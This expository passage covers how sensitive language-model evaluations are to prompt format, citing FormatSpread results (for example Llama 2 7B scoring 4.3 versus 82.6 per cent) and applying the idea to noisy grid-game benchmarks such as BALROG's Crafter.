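One study used a small grammar to generate prompt formats with the same meaning. With only ten formats per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. In an extreme case, Llama 2 7B classified 4.3 per cent of examples correctly with colons after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6 per cent without them. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points over 320 formats and a maximum of 56.

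Testing every format on every example is expensive, so the FormatSpread program uses half its tests to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. It tries formats on small batches of examples, then runs more tests on those that seem best or worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 tests per task, its estimate of the spread between the best and worst formats was within one point of the true value, compared with four points when the tests were divided equally among formats. The search on GPT-3.5 cost less than ten dollars per task on average.

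For a grid game, the formats tested could include coordinates in either order, different map symbols, and object lists sorted by name or by distance. All of them should contain the same facts. The test can also include maps and prose, but any difference in results between them would then partly reflect differences in content.

Games need more repetitions than classification tasks because their scores are noisy. BALROG's Crafter scores often have a standard error of about 3 points. With that much error, the highest and lowest scores among five equally good formats would still differ by about 7 points on average. Playing the same levels in every format and comparing scores level by level reduces this noise. Each model also needs its own test, since Sclar and colleagues found that the formats that suited one model correlated only weakly with those that suited another. A table with every model's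 score in every format shows whether the ranking holds.
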